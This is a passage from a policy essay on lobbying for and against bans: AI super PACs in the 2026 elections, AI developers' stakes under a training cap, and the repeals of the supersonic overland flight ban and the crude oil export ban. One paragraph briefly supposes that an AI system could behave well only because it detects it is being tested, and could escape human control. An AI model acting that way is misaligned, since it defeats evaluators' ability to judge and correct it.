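| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $20 million in February 2026 to a linked nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Raised | More than $140 million by April 2026, by its own count and with affiliated groups | At least the $21 million above |
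| Spent | $28.4 million by mid-October 2026 | $16.6 million on congressional races by 22 June 2026 |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

Information on Leading the Future's donors comes from filings cited in Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026), and the network's own total of $140 million comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Part of that total was presumably pledged or given to nonprofits, because all AI-focused PACs on both sides had raised $107 million by August, according to Jenkins' *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). The figures for Public First's spending and Anthropic's gift come from a June report by WYSU (2026), a public radio station.

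Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The condition may not have made much difference, because a group that receives $20 million for its other work can spend more of its remaining donations on campaigns. The two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Leading the Future's share was probably a little over $20 million, so the network that wanted more regulation seems to have outspent the one that wanted less.

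At first Leading the Future looked like one of Olson's privileged groups, in which a few members gain enough to pay for everyone. But it received no new donations between July and September 2026. Ron Conway, an investor who had helped to fund it, regretted doing so, according to a colleague. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff objected. (It was apparently a second one, since filings still credit him and his wife with $25 million.)

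Olson's theory treats a company as a single actor with a single interest, which was wrong in this case. OpenAI's president funded a campaign against strict rules, the company endorsed some rules, and employees made the president take back part of his money. Researchers with scarce skills can threaten to leave for a competitor, so their employer has to listen. A ban would probably weaken employees' influence, because they would have fewer competitors to go to and those most worried about AI might already have left.

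### Alex Bores and the New York primary

The most expensive fight took place in a Manhattan congressional district so Democratic that the June primary effectively chose its next member. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Estimates of the two camps' combined spending range from $21.3 million (Sledge) to $27 million (Fortune, 2026), probably because they count different committees.

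Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." He later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of the industry.

The spending against Bores might still have been worthwhile if it had frightened other politicians. The crypto industry's PACs had gained influence this way after they helped to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group, argues that the attack on Bores had the opposite effect. Calvin told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and Bores finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Public First's $15 million must also have helped him, but the group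 might not have spent so much if nobody had been attacking him.

Josh Vlasto, one of the founders of Leading the Future, said only that the group would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

### Safe seats and close races

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and only one had lost, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Public First's nonprofit had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores had lost. These records are weak evidence of the spending's effect, because a group can win most of its races by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

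In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026), Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks political spending by AI and crypto companies, separates competitive races from the rest. She counts a general-election race as competitive if the Cook Political Report, a forecasting newsletter, rates it a toss-up or as leaning toward one party. For primaries, she looks for close polling. By her count, the two industries' PACs spent money in 171 contests, of which only 44 were competitive.

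The crypto industry's electoral success depends heavily on how it is measured. Its largest network, Fairshake, told a newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of Fairshake's money went to losing candidates.

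White reported the day after the election that AI and crypto groups together had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the first 12 competitive races called and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of that was crypto money, including $64 million in the Ohio Senate race, which Brown won to return to the Senate. Over the whole election cycle, AI groups spent $79 million across 68 seats, compared with $170.5 million from crypto groups. The table below includes only AI money. The figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, except those for Montana, which are Sataua's.

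| Race | AI group | Sum | Candidate it helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and an allied PAC | $4.1 million | Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $1.0 million | Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First | $0.96 million | Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $0.81 million | Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
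| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future | $0.59 million | Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future | $0.51 million | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $0.17 million | Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $0.08 million | Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First and You Can Push Back | $1.58 million | Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |
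| North Carolina, 1st district | Guardrails Alliance | $0.61 million | Don Davis (D) | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $0.26 million | Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

Of the $10.7 million in these races, $8.2 million, or 77 per cent, went to candidates who lost in November. Leading the Future spent all of its $5.2 million on losing candidates, and the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, did the same with its $2.1 million. The groups that wanted stronger safeguards (Public First, Guardrails Alliance and You Can Push Back) spent 72 per cent of their $3.4 million on winning candidates. Some of the money, including what Public First spent on Marques and Ricketts, was for primaries that the candidates did win.

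The candidates' party explains these results better than AI does. All eight losers were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won both chambers by wide margins. In Florida's 25th district, where the two networks backed opposing candidates, Sataua reports that Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, who won, and Public First spent $857,000 on the Republican, who lost. Including that race lowers the share of the safety groups' spending that went to winners from 72 to 57 per cent.

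The New York primary changes the totals even more. With it included in the table, 69 per cent of the AI money was still on the losing side, but Leading the Future had 61 per cent of its money on the winning side, and the safety groups had 87 per cent of theirs on the losing side. This one contest reverses the ranking of the two camps, although Leading the Future gained almost nothing from it.

### What the industry groups said about the result

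Industry-backed groups had argued before the vote that people did not dislike AI enough to change their votes, and that safety groups were trying to take credit for victories they had not caused. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found some support for this in the polls. Less than half a per cent of voters in a New York Times/Siena survey named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their vote. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 per cent named AI as the country's most important problem.

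Democratic campaigns evidently thought AI would help them, since it ranked sixth among the topics of their advertising. Annie Andrews, who won the South Carolina seat, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and attacked her for having the industry's support. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The evidence suggests that AI moved some votes but decided few races, a smaller effect than safety groups such as Public First claimed.

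The industry had lost some of its confidence by October, when Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. By late that month, only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its $200,000 of support for Nathaniel Moran, a Republican co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, fits poorly with its original purpose.

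Spending on safe seats makes sense for a group that wants to be heard after the election. AI companies and their executives also gave directly to party leaders who were in no danger of losing. Citation Needed, White's tracker, records $108,887 for Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, and $104,300 for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. Such gifts help a company get meetings with these leaders, and the industry had achieved more in private conversations than in elections.

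A repeal campaign would face a different Congress from the one Leading the Future hoped for. One of its new senators, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI three weeks before he won. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members to fear industry PACs less and companies to soften their opposition to regulation to avoid upsetting the new majority. But he wrote this the morning after the election, and the industry has two years to rebuild its reputation for winning. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has argued that business does best when voters are not paying attention, and repeal of a ban would be hard to keep out of the news.

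### Two letters in one week

The companies also disagreed in public. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang posted an open letter in defence of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Meta, Microsoft and the search company Perplexity signed it, and OpenAI joined later. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models after the Beijing company Moonshot released one that rivalled the best American systems.

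Forlini doubts that principle explains most of the signatures. Nvidia sells more chips if more people can run capable models. Replit, a software company that also signed, builds its products on other firms' models and benefits when those get cheaper. OpenAI may have feared that if the government banned Chinese models, it would start deciding which American ones could be sold. Amodei did not sign. He also opposed a ban on open models, calling it protectionist and ineffective, but he rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps cybersecurity defenders more than attackers.

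Within days, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They worried that AI would speed up its own development until people could no longer understand or control it.

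The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the statement's signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. Anthropic had called in June for a way to pause development worldwide. Soon after the July incident at OpenAI, Altman said the company had helped word the statement and that he had discussed the "need" to slow down with White House officials.

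Zuckerberg disagreed, although Meta's chief scientist had signed. He told the New York Times that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values". According to Semafor, he also argued in the Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". This position also suited Meta's interests, since the company was trying to catch up with its competitors.

The signatories said competition prevented any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls this a prisoner's dilemma, the game theory term for a situation in which everyone would do better if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, disagreed: "It is their company. They could just stop." Other critics suspected the leading companies of wanting rules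 that would keep newcomers out.

Both complaints have some force, but neither shows that the leaders would fight a ban that applied to everyone. A company can sincerely want a rule that binds its competitors and still refuse to follow it alone, just as a citizen can support a tax without sending the government extra money. The endorsement committed the leaders to very little, though, because they were supporting a request for tools that do not exist yet. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by September the leaders of all the major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and for urgent federal legislation. Trump dismissed the idea as part of a "SICK conspiracy", so the leaders did not have to show what they would give up.

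### Leaders and followers under a ban

Whether a developer would accept a cap on training depends on what it already has. Under Barnett's cap it would keep its share of today's market. Without a cap it would have a chance of winning a much larger market, but it would have to pay for the race. It does better under the cap if:

share of today's market × value of that market > chance of winning × value of winning − cost of racing

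All the numbers below are invented. Suppose existing models would earn developers $800 billion in total under a cap, and winning the race would be worth $2 trillion.

| | Leading developer | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Share of today's market | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of winning the race | 35% | 15% |
| Cost of racing | $300 billion | $200 billion |
| Value of racing | $400 billion | $100 billion |
| Value of racing, with a 10% risk of a disaster that destroys the prize | $330 billion | $70 billion |
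| Value under a cap that leaves existing models on sale | $400 billion | $40 billion |
| Value under a ban that also covers existing models | $0 | $0 |

The leader is indifferent to the cap if it ignores the risk of disaster, but prefers the cap by $70 billion if it takes that risk into account. The follower prefers to race in both cases, because the cap would lock it into a small share of the market. It would become indifferent only if it put the risk at 20 per cent.

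Companies have roughly followed this pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have leading models, supported both Trump's testing plan and the pacing statement. Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies trailed those two, helped to stop the plan. But Musk and Zuckerberg also run large businesses unrelated to AI models, and they may simply disagree about the danger, so the pattern does not prove that market position determines which side a company takes. Google is harder to place. It has a strong model, and Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI work, wants a body to review models before release, but the company did not officially endorse the statement as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

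The last row of the table would apply to the Sanders–Casar bill if a court read its precursor clause literally. The leader would then lose $400 billion and the follower $100 billion. The developers most likely to accept Barnett's cap would therefore have the strongest reason to fight the Sanders–Casar bill.

Even the leading developers might stop supporting a cap. If the leader raised its estimate of its chance of winning from 35 to 45 per cent, racing would be worth $600 billion to it before accounting for disaster, and $510 billion with the 10 per cent risk included. A company that believed it was about to pull ahead would turn against the cap. By Anthropic's account, AI was already leading more than a quarter of the company's research and development in September, and progress of that sort could lead a developer to believe it was about to pull ahead.

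Shareholders would add to the pressure. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, about 40 times its annualized revenue for the first half of 2026. In that half it took in $16.3 billion and reported a net loss of $80.7 billion. The price makes sense only if investors expect enormous growth, and a cap would remove much of that growth. Amodei might still support a cap that also bound his rivals, but he would be asking his shareholders to accept a large loss.

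Companies further behind would differ in how they responded. Meta and xAI have the money to race and would probably lead the campaign for repeal. Replit and similar firms could accept a cap as long as they could still get existing models from several competing suppliers. A small developer that hoped to train its first large model would have to abandon that plan, but it would have little money for lobbying and, like other would-be entrants, good reason to leave the lobbying to others.

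Venture capitalists could lobby for repeal on behalf of start-ups. A fund that owns parts of many start-ups gains from repeal whichever of them succeeds, so it has less reason to leave the expense to others. Andreessen Horowitz and its executives have funded both Leading the Future and the crypto industry's Fairshake (Duong, 2026, *Big tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections*). They could also pay for a repeal campaign on behalf of companies that have no product to sell, including some that have not yet been named.

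## A company not yet in the market: the US ban on supersonic flight over land, 1973–2025

Boom Supersonic, a Colorado company that Blake Scholl founded in 2014, wants to build an airliner that flies faster than sound. It has investors and airline orders but has never flown a paying passenger. A Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule has banned civil aircraft from flying that fast over the United States since 1973. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the rule, which remains in force while the agency works on a replacement. Even so, Boom and its allies have already got further than the theory of lobbying would predict for a company with no product on the market.

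### Why the ban lasted

An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a sonic boom, a crack like thunder that people hear all along its route. In 1964 the FAA tested public reaction by having military jets fly over Oklahoma City, where residents heard about 1,250 booms. *SST's promise of speed and new science may be slowed by ANTI-NOISE*, an article by the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions, reports that about 40 per cent of residents believed the booms had damaged their homes. Nearly three in ten considered the noise a serious local problem. Engineers found little structural damage, but environmental groups, farmers and civic organisations joined the opposition.

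The 1973 rule prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1, the speed of sound, without special authorisation. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA's proposal to repeal the rule, explains the original reasoning. Researchers could not say how much sonic boom people would accept, and nobody could monitor or control booms well enough to enforce a limit, so the FAA banned supersonic speed to prevent the noise. It said at the time that it did not object to speed itself and that aircraft might one day fly supersonic without a boom reaching the ground. It offered special authorisations partly so that someone could try to prove this was possible.

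No strong American company fought the rule, because none had a supersonic airliner. Congress had stopped funding Boeing's in 1971. The rule mainly hurt Concorde, which was British and French. Jalopnik's *Trump Lifts 52-Year Ban On Supersonic Flights With Executive Order* describes shielding American manufacturers from Concorde as one of the ban's purposes. The FAA cited only noise, but whatever the motive, the rule did protect the makers of slower jets on routes across the country. After Concorde retired in 2003, no American company had much to gain from keeping the ban.

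Few companies asked for an exception. In the rule's first 50 years, two aircraft received special authorisations, the experimental SpaceShipOne in 2003 and a Gulfstream business jet in 2010. Boom received the third authorisation in 2024, and another start-up, Hermeus, the fourth in 2026.

### Keeping the boom off the ground

Boom raised $100 million from investors in 2019, and United Airlines and American Airlines later ordered its planned airliner, Overture. The technical case for lifting the ban came largely from NASA, which has studied two ways to make supersonic flight quieter. The shape of its X-59 research aircraft keeps the shock waves from merging, so people on the ground should hear a soft thump. The other method, Mach cutoff, needs no special shape. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground than in the cold air where airliners cruise. If an aircraft flies only slightly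 faster than the speed of sound around it, its shock waves bend back upwards in the warmer air below before they reach the ground. NASA's microphones picked up only a low rumble, about as loud as background street noise.

Boom's small test jet, the XB-1, first flew faster than sound in January 2025. BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026) calls it the first independently developed jet to do so. The FAA credits Boom with demonstrating Mach cutoff on 10 February. NASA had published its own results on Mach cutoff in 2016, but now a company with airline customers had shown that it could use the technique.

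Mach cutoff gives up much of the speed that makes a supersonic airliner attractive. It works only while the aircraft moves over the ground more slowly than sound travels at ground level. The FAA's web page *Supersonic Flight* gives the speed of sound as about 770 miles per hour and the speed of ordinary airliners as 550 to 600. In still air, the technique would make a flight 28 to 40 per cent faster. During the House debate on a bill to lift the ban (Congressional Record, 2026), Representative Taylor of Ohio looked forward to flying from Washington to Los Angeles in two hours. Covering the roughly 2,300 miles in that time would require 1,150 miles per hour, about Overture's top speed of Mach 1.7, and at that speed the boom would reach the ground. At 770 miles per hour the trip would take three hours, compared with about four today.

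### An order, a proposal and a bill

Representative Troy Nehls of Texas and Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, both Republicans, introduced the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act on 14 May 2025, three months after Boom's demonstration. The bill would require the FAA to allow supersonic flight as long as no boom reached the ground. Trump issued an order on 6 June without waiting for Congress to pass the bill. In the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (2025), he complained that old rules were "ceding leadership to foreign adversaries". He could act alone because Congress, according to slides from the National Academies, had already given the FAA authority over aircraft noise and sonic booms.

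An executive order cannot repeal a federal regulation by itself, so the ban was still in place when Jalopnik reported in a headline that Trump had lifted it. The FAA has to propose a new rule, invite comments and then issue a final version, and it has not finished that process.

| Step | What it requires | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2025 | Repeal within 180 days | The FAA missed the deadline of 3 December 2025 |
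| FAA's first rule | A limit on booms in place of the limit on speed | Proposal published in July 2026; comments closed on 17 August; final rule planned by mid-2027 |
| FAA's second rule | Noise limits for take-off, landing and cruise | Proposal due by 6 December 2026; final rule planned by mid-2027 |
| Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act | Repeal by law, within a year of enactment | Passed the House in March 2026; a Senate committee approved it in July |

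The first rule would allow an aircraft to exceed Mach 1 if its boom added no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot to the air pressure at the ground. Concorde's boom added about 2 pounds per square foot. Once an operator had convinced the FAA that it could stay within the limit, it would not need permission for individual flights. The agency does not expect this rule alone to lead anyone to seek approval for a supersonic airliner, since the airport noise limits would still be missing. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that the FAA may also now approve supersonic test flights without a full environmental review.

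The bill still matters to the industry, because a later president could reverse an FAA rule more easily than an act of Congress. The House passed it by voice vote, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and no member spoke against it. Shomari Figures, an Alabama Democrat, backed it, saying it would give travellers more time with their families.

### Who spoke for people on the ground

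In August 2018, 38 environmental, health and community groups persuaded the Senate to reject an earlier provision that would have lifted the ban, according to a campaigners' statement carried by Common Dreams (2019). This is the groups' own account, but the law Congress passed that October did leave the ban in place and instead told the FAA to take the lead on supersonic policy.

The FAA then proposed to simplify how it authorises test flights. AIN's *Environmentalists* (2019) reports that the Center for Biological Diversity filed an objection with 27 other groups. Many residents also wrote in, but they complained about new flight paths for ordinary airliners. The FAA finished the rule in January 2021, and it became part of the process under which Boom later flew the XB-1.

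The ban had prevented civil sonic booms for half a century, so by 2026 hardly anyone living under the proposed routes had heard one at home. That made it hard to organise people against the risk of their return. Two large national organisations, Earthjustice and the Sierra Club, still filed comments on the 2026 proposal asking the FAA to keep the ban. Earthjustice argued that supersonic aircraft burn seven to nine times as much fuel as ordinary ones, pollute the air and serve only the wealthiest passengers. Mach cutoff does not reduce fuel use or pollution, so these objections would apply even if the flights were silent.

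Other critics disputed the FAA's proposal to measure a boom by its peak pressure. *The FAA's Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric* (de Vries, 2026) explains that peak pressure leaves out a boom's pitch, its length and how suddenly it begins, all of which affect how annoying it is. Many acousticians prefer a scale of perceived loudness. NASA's researchers had concluded in 2016 that pressure alone was not enough to describe Mach cutoff.

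Residents had less access to the FAA than the industry did while the agency prepared its proposal. In August 2025 the FAA held eight listening sessions with six manufacturers, including Boom, Boeing and Gulfstream, and two trade associations. It also consulted the Environmental Protection Agency, but it lists no session with a residents' or environmental group. The ban's defenders may have their best remaining chance in court, since federal law requires the FAA to protect the public from sonic booms and Earthjustice already accuses it of failing to do so.

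### Why Boom did not leave the work to others

Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud's model implies that a company hoping to enter a market should lobby weakly, because later competitors would share the gains. Boom's rivals will benefit, since the FAA treats Mach cutoff as a generic technique that any operator may use, and it expects five operators to apply in the first five years. But designing and certifying an airliner takes many years and a lot of money, so the first company to finish might have the market to itself for a while.

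An invented example shows how much a lead over competitors could be worth. Suppose a start-up has a 10 per cent chance of getting its aircraft into service, and a lobbying campaign would raise the chance of repeal by five percentage points. If the start-up then earned $500 million a year until a competitor arrived four years later, the campaign would be worth $10 million to it (10 per cent × 5 per cent × 4 × $500 million). A $5 million campaign would break even with a two-year lead. If competitors arrived on the same day and drove profits to zero, the campaign would be worth nothing, as the model predicts.

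Boom's most persuasive advocacy was its test flights, which gave politicians a reason to change the law. They also cost little extra, because Boom had to build and fly a test aircraft anyway to develop its airliner and reassure investors. In Olson's terms, the lobbying was partly a by-product of engineering. Boom could also rely on existing trade bodies, which Olson thought would-be entrants usually lacked. The NBAA (2025), which represents business aviation, welcomed the bill. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a comment to the FAA from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, supported repeal.

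Having no business opponent probably helped as much as any of this. Boeing and Gulfstream took part in the FAA's sessions, and the agency reports that the industry supported a gradual move to a noise limit. Two large airlines had ordered Overture. This was client politics in Wilson's terms. Repeal also let politicians of both parties support American leadership in aviation without spending public money. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Lead the World* (2025) promised that American companies would "dominate supersonic flight once again".

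It is hard to say how much Boom contributed to the result. Trump already favored deregulation and national prestige, and he might have issued the order without a campaign. But the XB-1's supersonic flights at least made it easier to lift the ban. The Senate had rejected repeal in 2018, when Boom had no supersonic test flight to point to, and the order came less than four months after the XB-1's demonstration.

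Repeal would not guarantee Boom a business. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October 2026 that Overture would miss its 2029 target, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). Boom has meanwhile turned to making gas turbines for AI data centres. *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports that a prototype of the engine core for both Overture and the turbines is now running. Under a general-AI ban, developers could similarly survive by selling narrow tools while they waited for the law to change. Boom would now have a reason to oppose such a ban, because the ban would reduce demand for its turbines.

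### The same argument for general AI

An AI developer could make much the same case as Boom. The FAA banned a speed because it could not control the noise, and Barnett's cap on training likewise restricts something easy to measure to prevent a harm that is harder to measure. A developer with a new safety method could argue that its large model was harmless and ask the government to replace the cap with a test of the model's behaviour. Politicians who had voted for the ban could accept this without admitting a mistake. They could say what Nehls told the House about the 1973 restrictions, that they were "appropriate for their time".

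The developer's claim would be much harder to prove than Boom's. A microphone can show whether a boom reached the ground, even if experts disagree about how annoying it was, but no instrument measures whether an AI system will stay under human control. A system might behave well in a test because it has detected that it is being tested. The developer would also have to build the prohibited system before anyone could test it. The FAA could let Boom try its idea in a remote area, where a failure would have caused a loud noise, and could have grounded the aircraft the next day, but a general AI system that escaped control might do irreversible damage.

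The FAA also never found out how much boom people will tolerate, the question that had stopped it in 1973. Instead, it chose a limit at which almost no boom is left. An AI regulator could do the same only if a developer showed that the chance of catastrophe was close to zero, and successful tests are weak evidence of that. If a system passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails less than about once in 1,000 times under similar conditions. That might be good enough for a noisy aircraft, but not for a system that could cause a catastrophe and that millions of people would use every day.

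A developer of general AI would probably also face better-funded critics than Boom did. By 2025, no American company depended on the supersonic ban. Makers of narrow AI tools, however, would have built businesses that depended on the ban on general AI, and they could pay experts to find fault with the developer's tests.

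## An industry that profited from a ban: US crude oil exports, 1975–2015

From 1975 to 2015, American law stopped oil companies from selling most of their crude oil abroad. The ban hurt oil producers, but in its last years it enriched some refiners, who could buy crude cheaply because it had few other buyers. The producers faced several business opponents in their campaign to lift the ban, while Boom faced none when it set out to end the supersonic ban. The producers won only after Republican leaders gave Democrats in Congress something else they wanted.

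### Cheap for 35 years, then expensive

In the early 1970s the US government held the price of American oil below the world price, which gave producers a reason to sell it abroad. In October 1973 Arab oil exporters cut off shipments to the United States, prices jumped, and Congress feared shortages. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 required the president to ban crude exports, with some exceptions. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Crude Oil Export Policy* (2014) traces the ban to the price controls and the embargo.

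The price controls ended in 1981, but the ban remained. American output was falling and imports were rising, so companies could easily sell their crude to refineries in the United States. Presidents allowed sales to Canada and some exports from Alaska and California, and there was little pressure to allow more.

Shale oil changed that. Drillers learned to bore sideways through rock and crack it open with water, sand and chemicals. *Crude Oil Markets* (2020), a study by the GAO, Congress's auditors, reports that output rose from 5.4 million barrels a day in 2009 to 9.4 million in 2015. Most of the new oil was light and low in sulphur. Many refineries had spent heavily on equipment for heavy crude from Canada and Latin America, so they would take more light oil only at a discount. For most of 2011 and 2012, American crude sold for at least $10 a barrel less than Brent, the North Sea oil that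 serves as the world benchmark, and the gap reached $30 at one point in 2011.

The ban caused only part of that gap. Pipelines had not kept up with drilling, and oil stuck in Oklahoma could not have reached a foreign buyer even if the law had allowed it. Exporting also costs about $6 to $8 a barrel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Crude Oil Exports and Related Provisions in P.L. 114-113*. With a gap of $10, an exporter would have made only $2 to $4 more per barrel than by selling at home.

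Producers also looked for ways round the ban. In June 2014 the Commerce Department ruled that companies could export condensate, an ultralight oil, after some basic processing. Market analysts pointed out that, depending on the time of year, the same liquid could count as condensate, which was banned, or as "natural gasoline", which was not. A ban on general AI would invite similar disputes over which systems count as narrow tools.

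### From producers to refiners

The law restricted crude oil but let refiners export petrol and diesel freely. A refiner could therefore buy its raw material at the low American price and sell its products at prices set by the world market. Whatever the ban took off the price of a barrel went from the company that pumped it to the company that refined it:

yearly transfer = discount caused by the ban × barrels refined at home per day × 365

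In 2015 the United States produced 9.4 million barrels a day and exported about half a million, which left 8.9 million for refineries at home. If the ban lowered the price by $5 a barrel, it moved $44.5 million a day from producers to refiners, or $16.2 billion a year. ICIS's *US congressional study sees benefits in renewed crude exports* (2014) reports the GAO's estimate that repeal would raise American crude prices by $2 to $8 a barrel. At those prices the transfer would be between $6.5 billion and $26 billion a year. (Companies that both pumped and refined oil paid part of this to themselves.)

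Some refiners depended on the discount more than others. Moving a barrel by rail from North Dakota to the East Coast cost about $12, so a refinery there gained only when the discount was larger than that. If North Dakota crude sold for $16 less than foreign crude, a hypothetical refinery using 300,000 barrels a day would save $4 a barrel after rail costs, or $438 million a year. If exports then shrank the discount to $8, rail would cost more than the discount saved, and the refinery would go back to foreign crude. It would lose the whole $438 million a year, along with much of what it had spent on rail terminals.

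Coate and Morris's theory that firms adapt to a policy and then defend it fits these refiners well. It also fits the shipping companies that ordered new tankers to carry crude between American ports, a trade that the law reserves for American-built ships with American crews. Both groups had invested in moving oil that the ban kept in the country.

### PACE and CRUDE

The oil industry's main trade association, the American Petroleum Institute (API), had members on both sides. The chief executives of 16 producers therefore set up a separate coalition for this one issue, Producers for American Crude Oil Exports (PACE), according to Fort Worth Business Press' *Inside the lobbying campaign to end the ban on crude oil exports*. Four refiners had already formed Consumers and Refiners United for Domestic Energy (CRUDE).

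| | PACE | CRUDE |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 16 producers, among them ConocoPhillips, Chesapeake, Continental Resources, Hess and Occidental | Alon USA, Monroe Energy, PBF Energy and Philadelphia Energy Solutions |
| Lobbying firm | Williams & Jensen | Peck Madigan Jones |
| Main argument | Exports would bring more drilling and jobs, and would not raise petrol prices | Nobody could be certain what exports would do to petrol prices |
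| Allies | Most Republicans, Democrats from oil states, and API | Most Democrats, and environmental, labour and consumer groups |

*Independents unite to lobby for US crude exports* names PACE's founding members and its lobbying firm. Washington Free Beacon's *Refinery Fight* names CRUDE's members and reports that three of its five lobbyists had worked for prominent Republicans. One was a former chief of staff to Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader. CRUDE could already count on most Democrats, and a few Republicans might have been enough to keep the ban. Monroe Energy belonged to Delta Air Lines, which had bought into refining to supply its own jet fuel.

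The refiners were few and had a lot at stake, but they were divided. Their trade association and several large refiners supported exports. API was also divided, but it campaigned hard for repeal. UPI (2015), citing The New York Times, reports that API spent a considerable part of its $70 million yearly advertising budget on the issue, and that supporters of repeal gave the Brookings Institution more than $1 million a year.

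The number of lobbyists who reported working on oil exports rose from as few as 16 in 2013 to 300 in the third quarter of 2015, according to an OpenSecrets analysis republished as InDepthNH's *Crude Export Issue Saw a Surge of Lobbying Ahead of Omnibus*. The organisations that employed them spent $38 million on lobbying in that quarter, on all issues. Even if all of it had gone on oil exports, it would have been less than one day's transfer at $5 a barrel. Oil interests greatly outspent environmental groups.

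With money on both sides, the contest model from earlier gives a fairly even fight. Suppose a typical producer also handles 300,000 barrels a day and would gain $5 on each, or about $548 million a year, while a typical refiner would lose $438 million. In the constant-cost version, the producers would win 56 per cent of the time. But they needed to win over the House, the Senate and the president. If each was a separate contest with the same odds, they would win all three only 17 per cent of the time. This roughly matches most of 2015, when the producers won in the House but stalled in the Senate.

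### What drivers feared and what the studies found

Most voters had no opinion on where crude oil should go, but they cared about the price of petrol, and CRUDE appealed to that concern. *GAO sees differing crude, product price impacts with more exports* (Snow) reports that CRUDE's spokesman cited a poll in which 78 per cent of likely New Hampshire voters wanted the government to be certain about the effect on petrol prices before it changed the law. He warned that politicians who voted for exports without that certainty faced "a huge political risk". New Hampshire was a useful place to poll because it votes early in presidential primaries.

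The question's wording strongly favored one answer, since few people would tell a pollster they want the government to act without knowing what will happen. A more neutral Reuters-Ipsos poll, cited by the Fuel Freedom Foundation, found Americans split about evenly on repeal. Opponents mainly worried that prices would rise.

Research suggested that lifting the ban would instead make petrol slightly cheaper. Petrol prices in the United States follow the world price of oil, so drivers had not benefited from cheap American crude. If producers could export, they would earn more per barrel and drill more, and the extra oil would slightly lower the world price. Four studies reviewed in GAO's *Crude Oil Export Restrictions* estimated the saving at 1.5 to 13 cents a gallon, although one found no measurable effect if oil was cheap. For someone who buys 500 gallons a year, that is $7.50 to $65.

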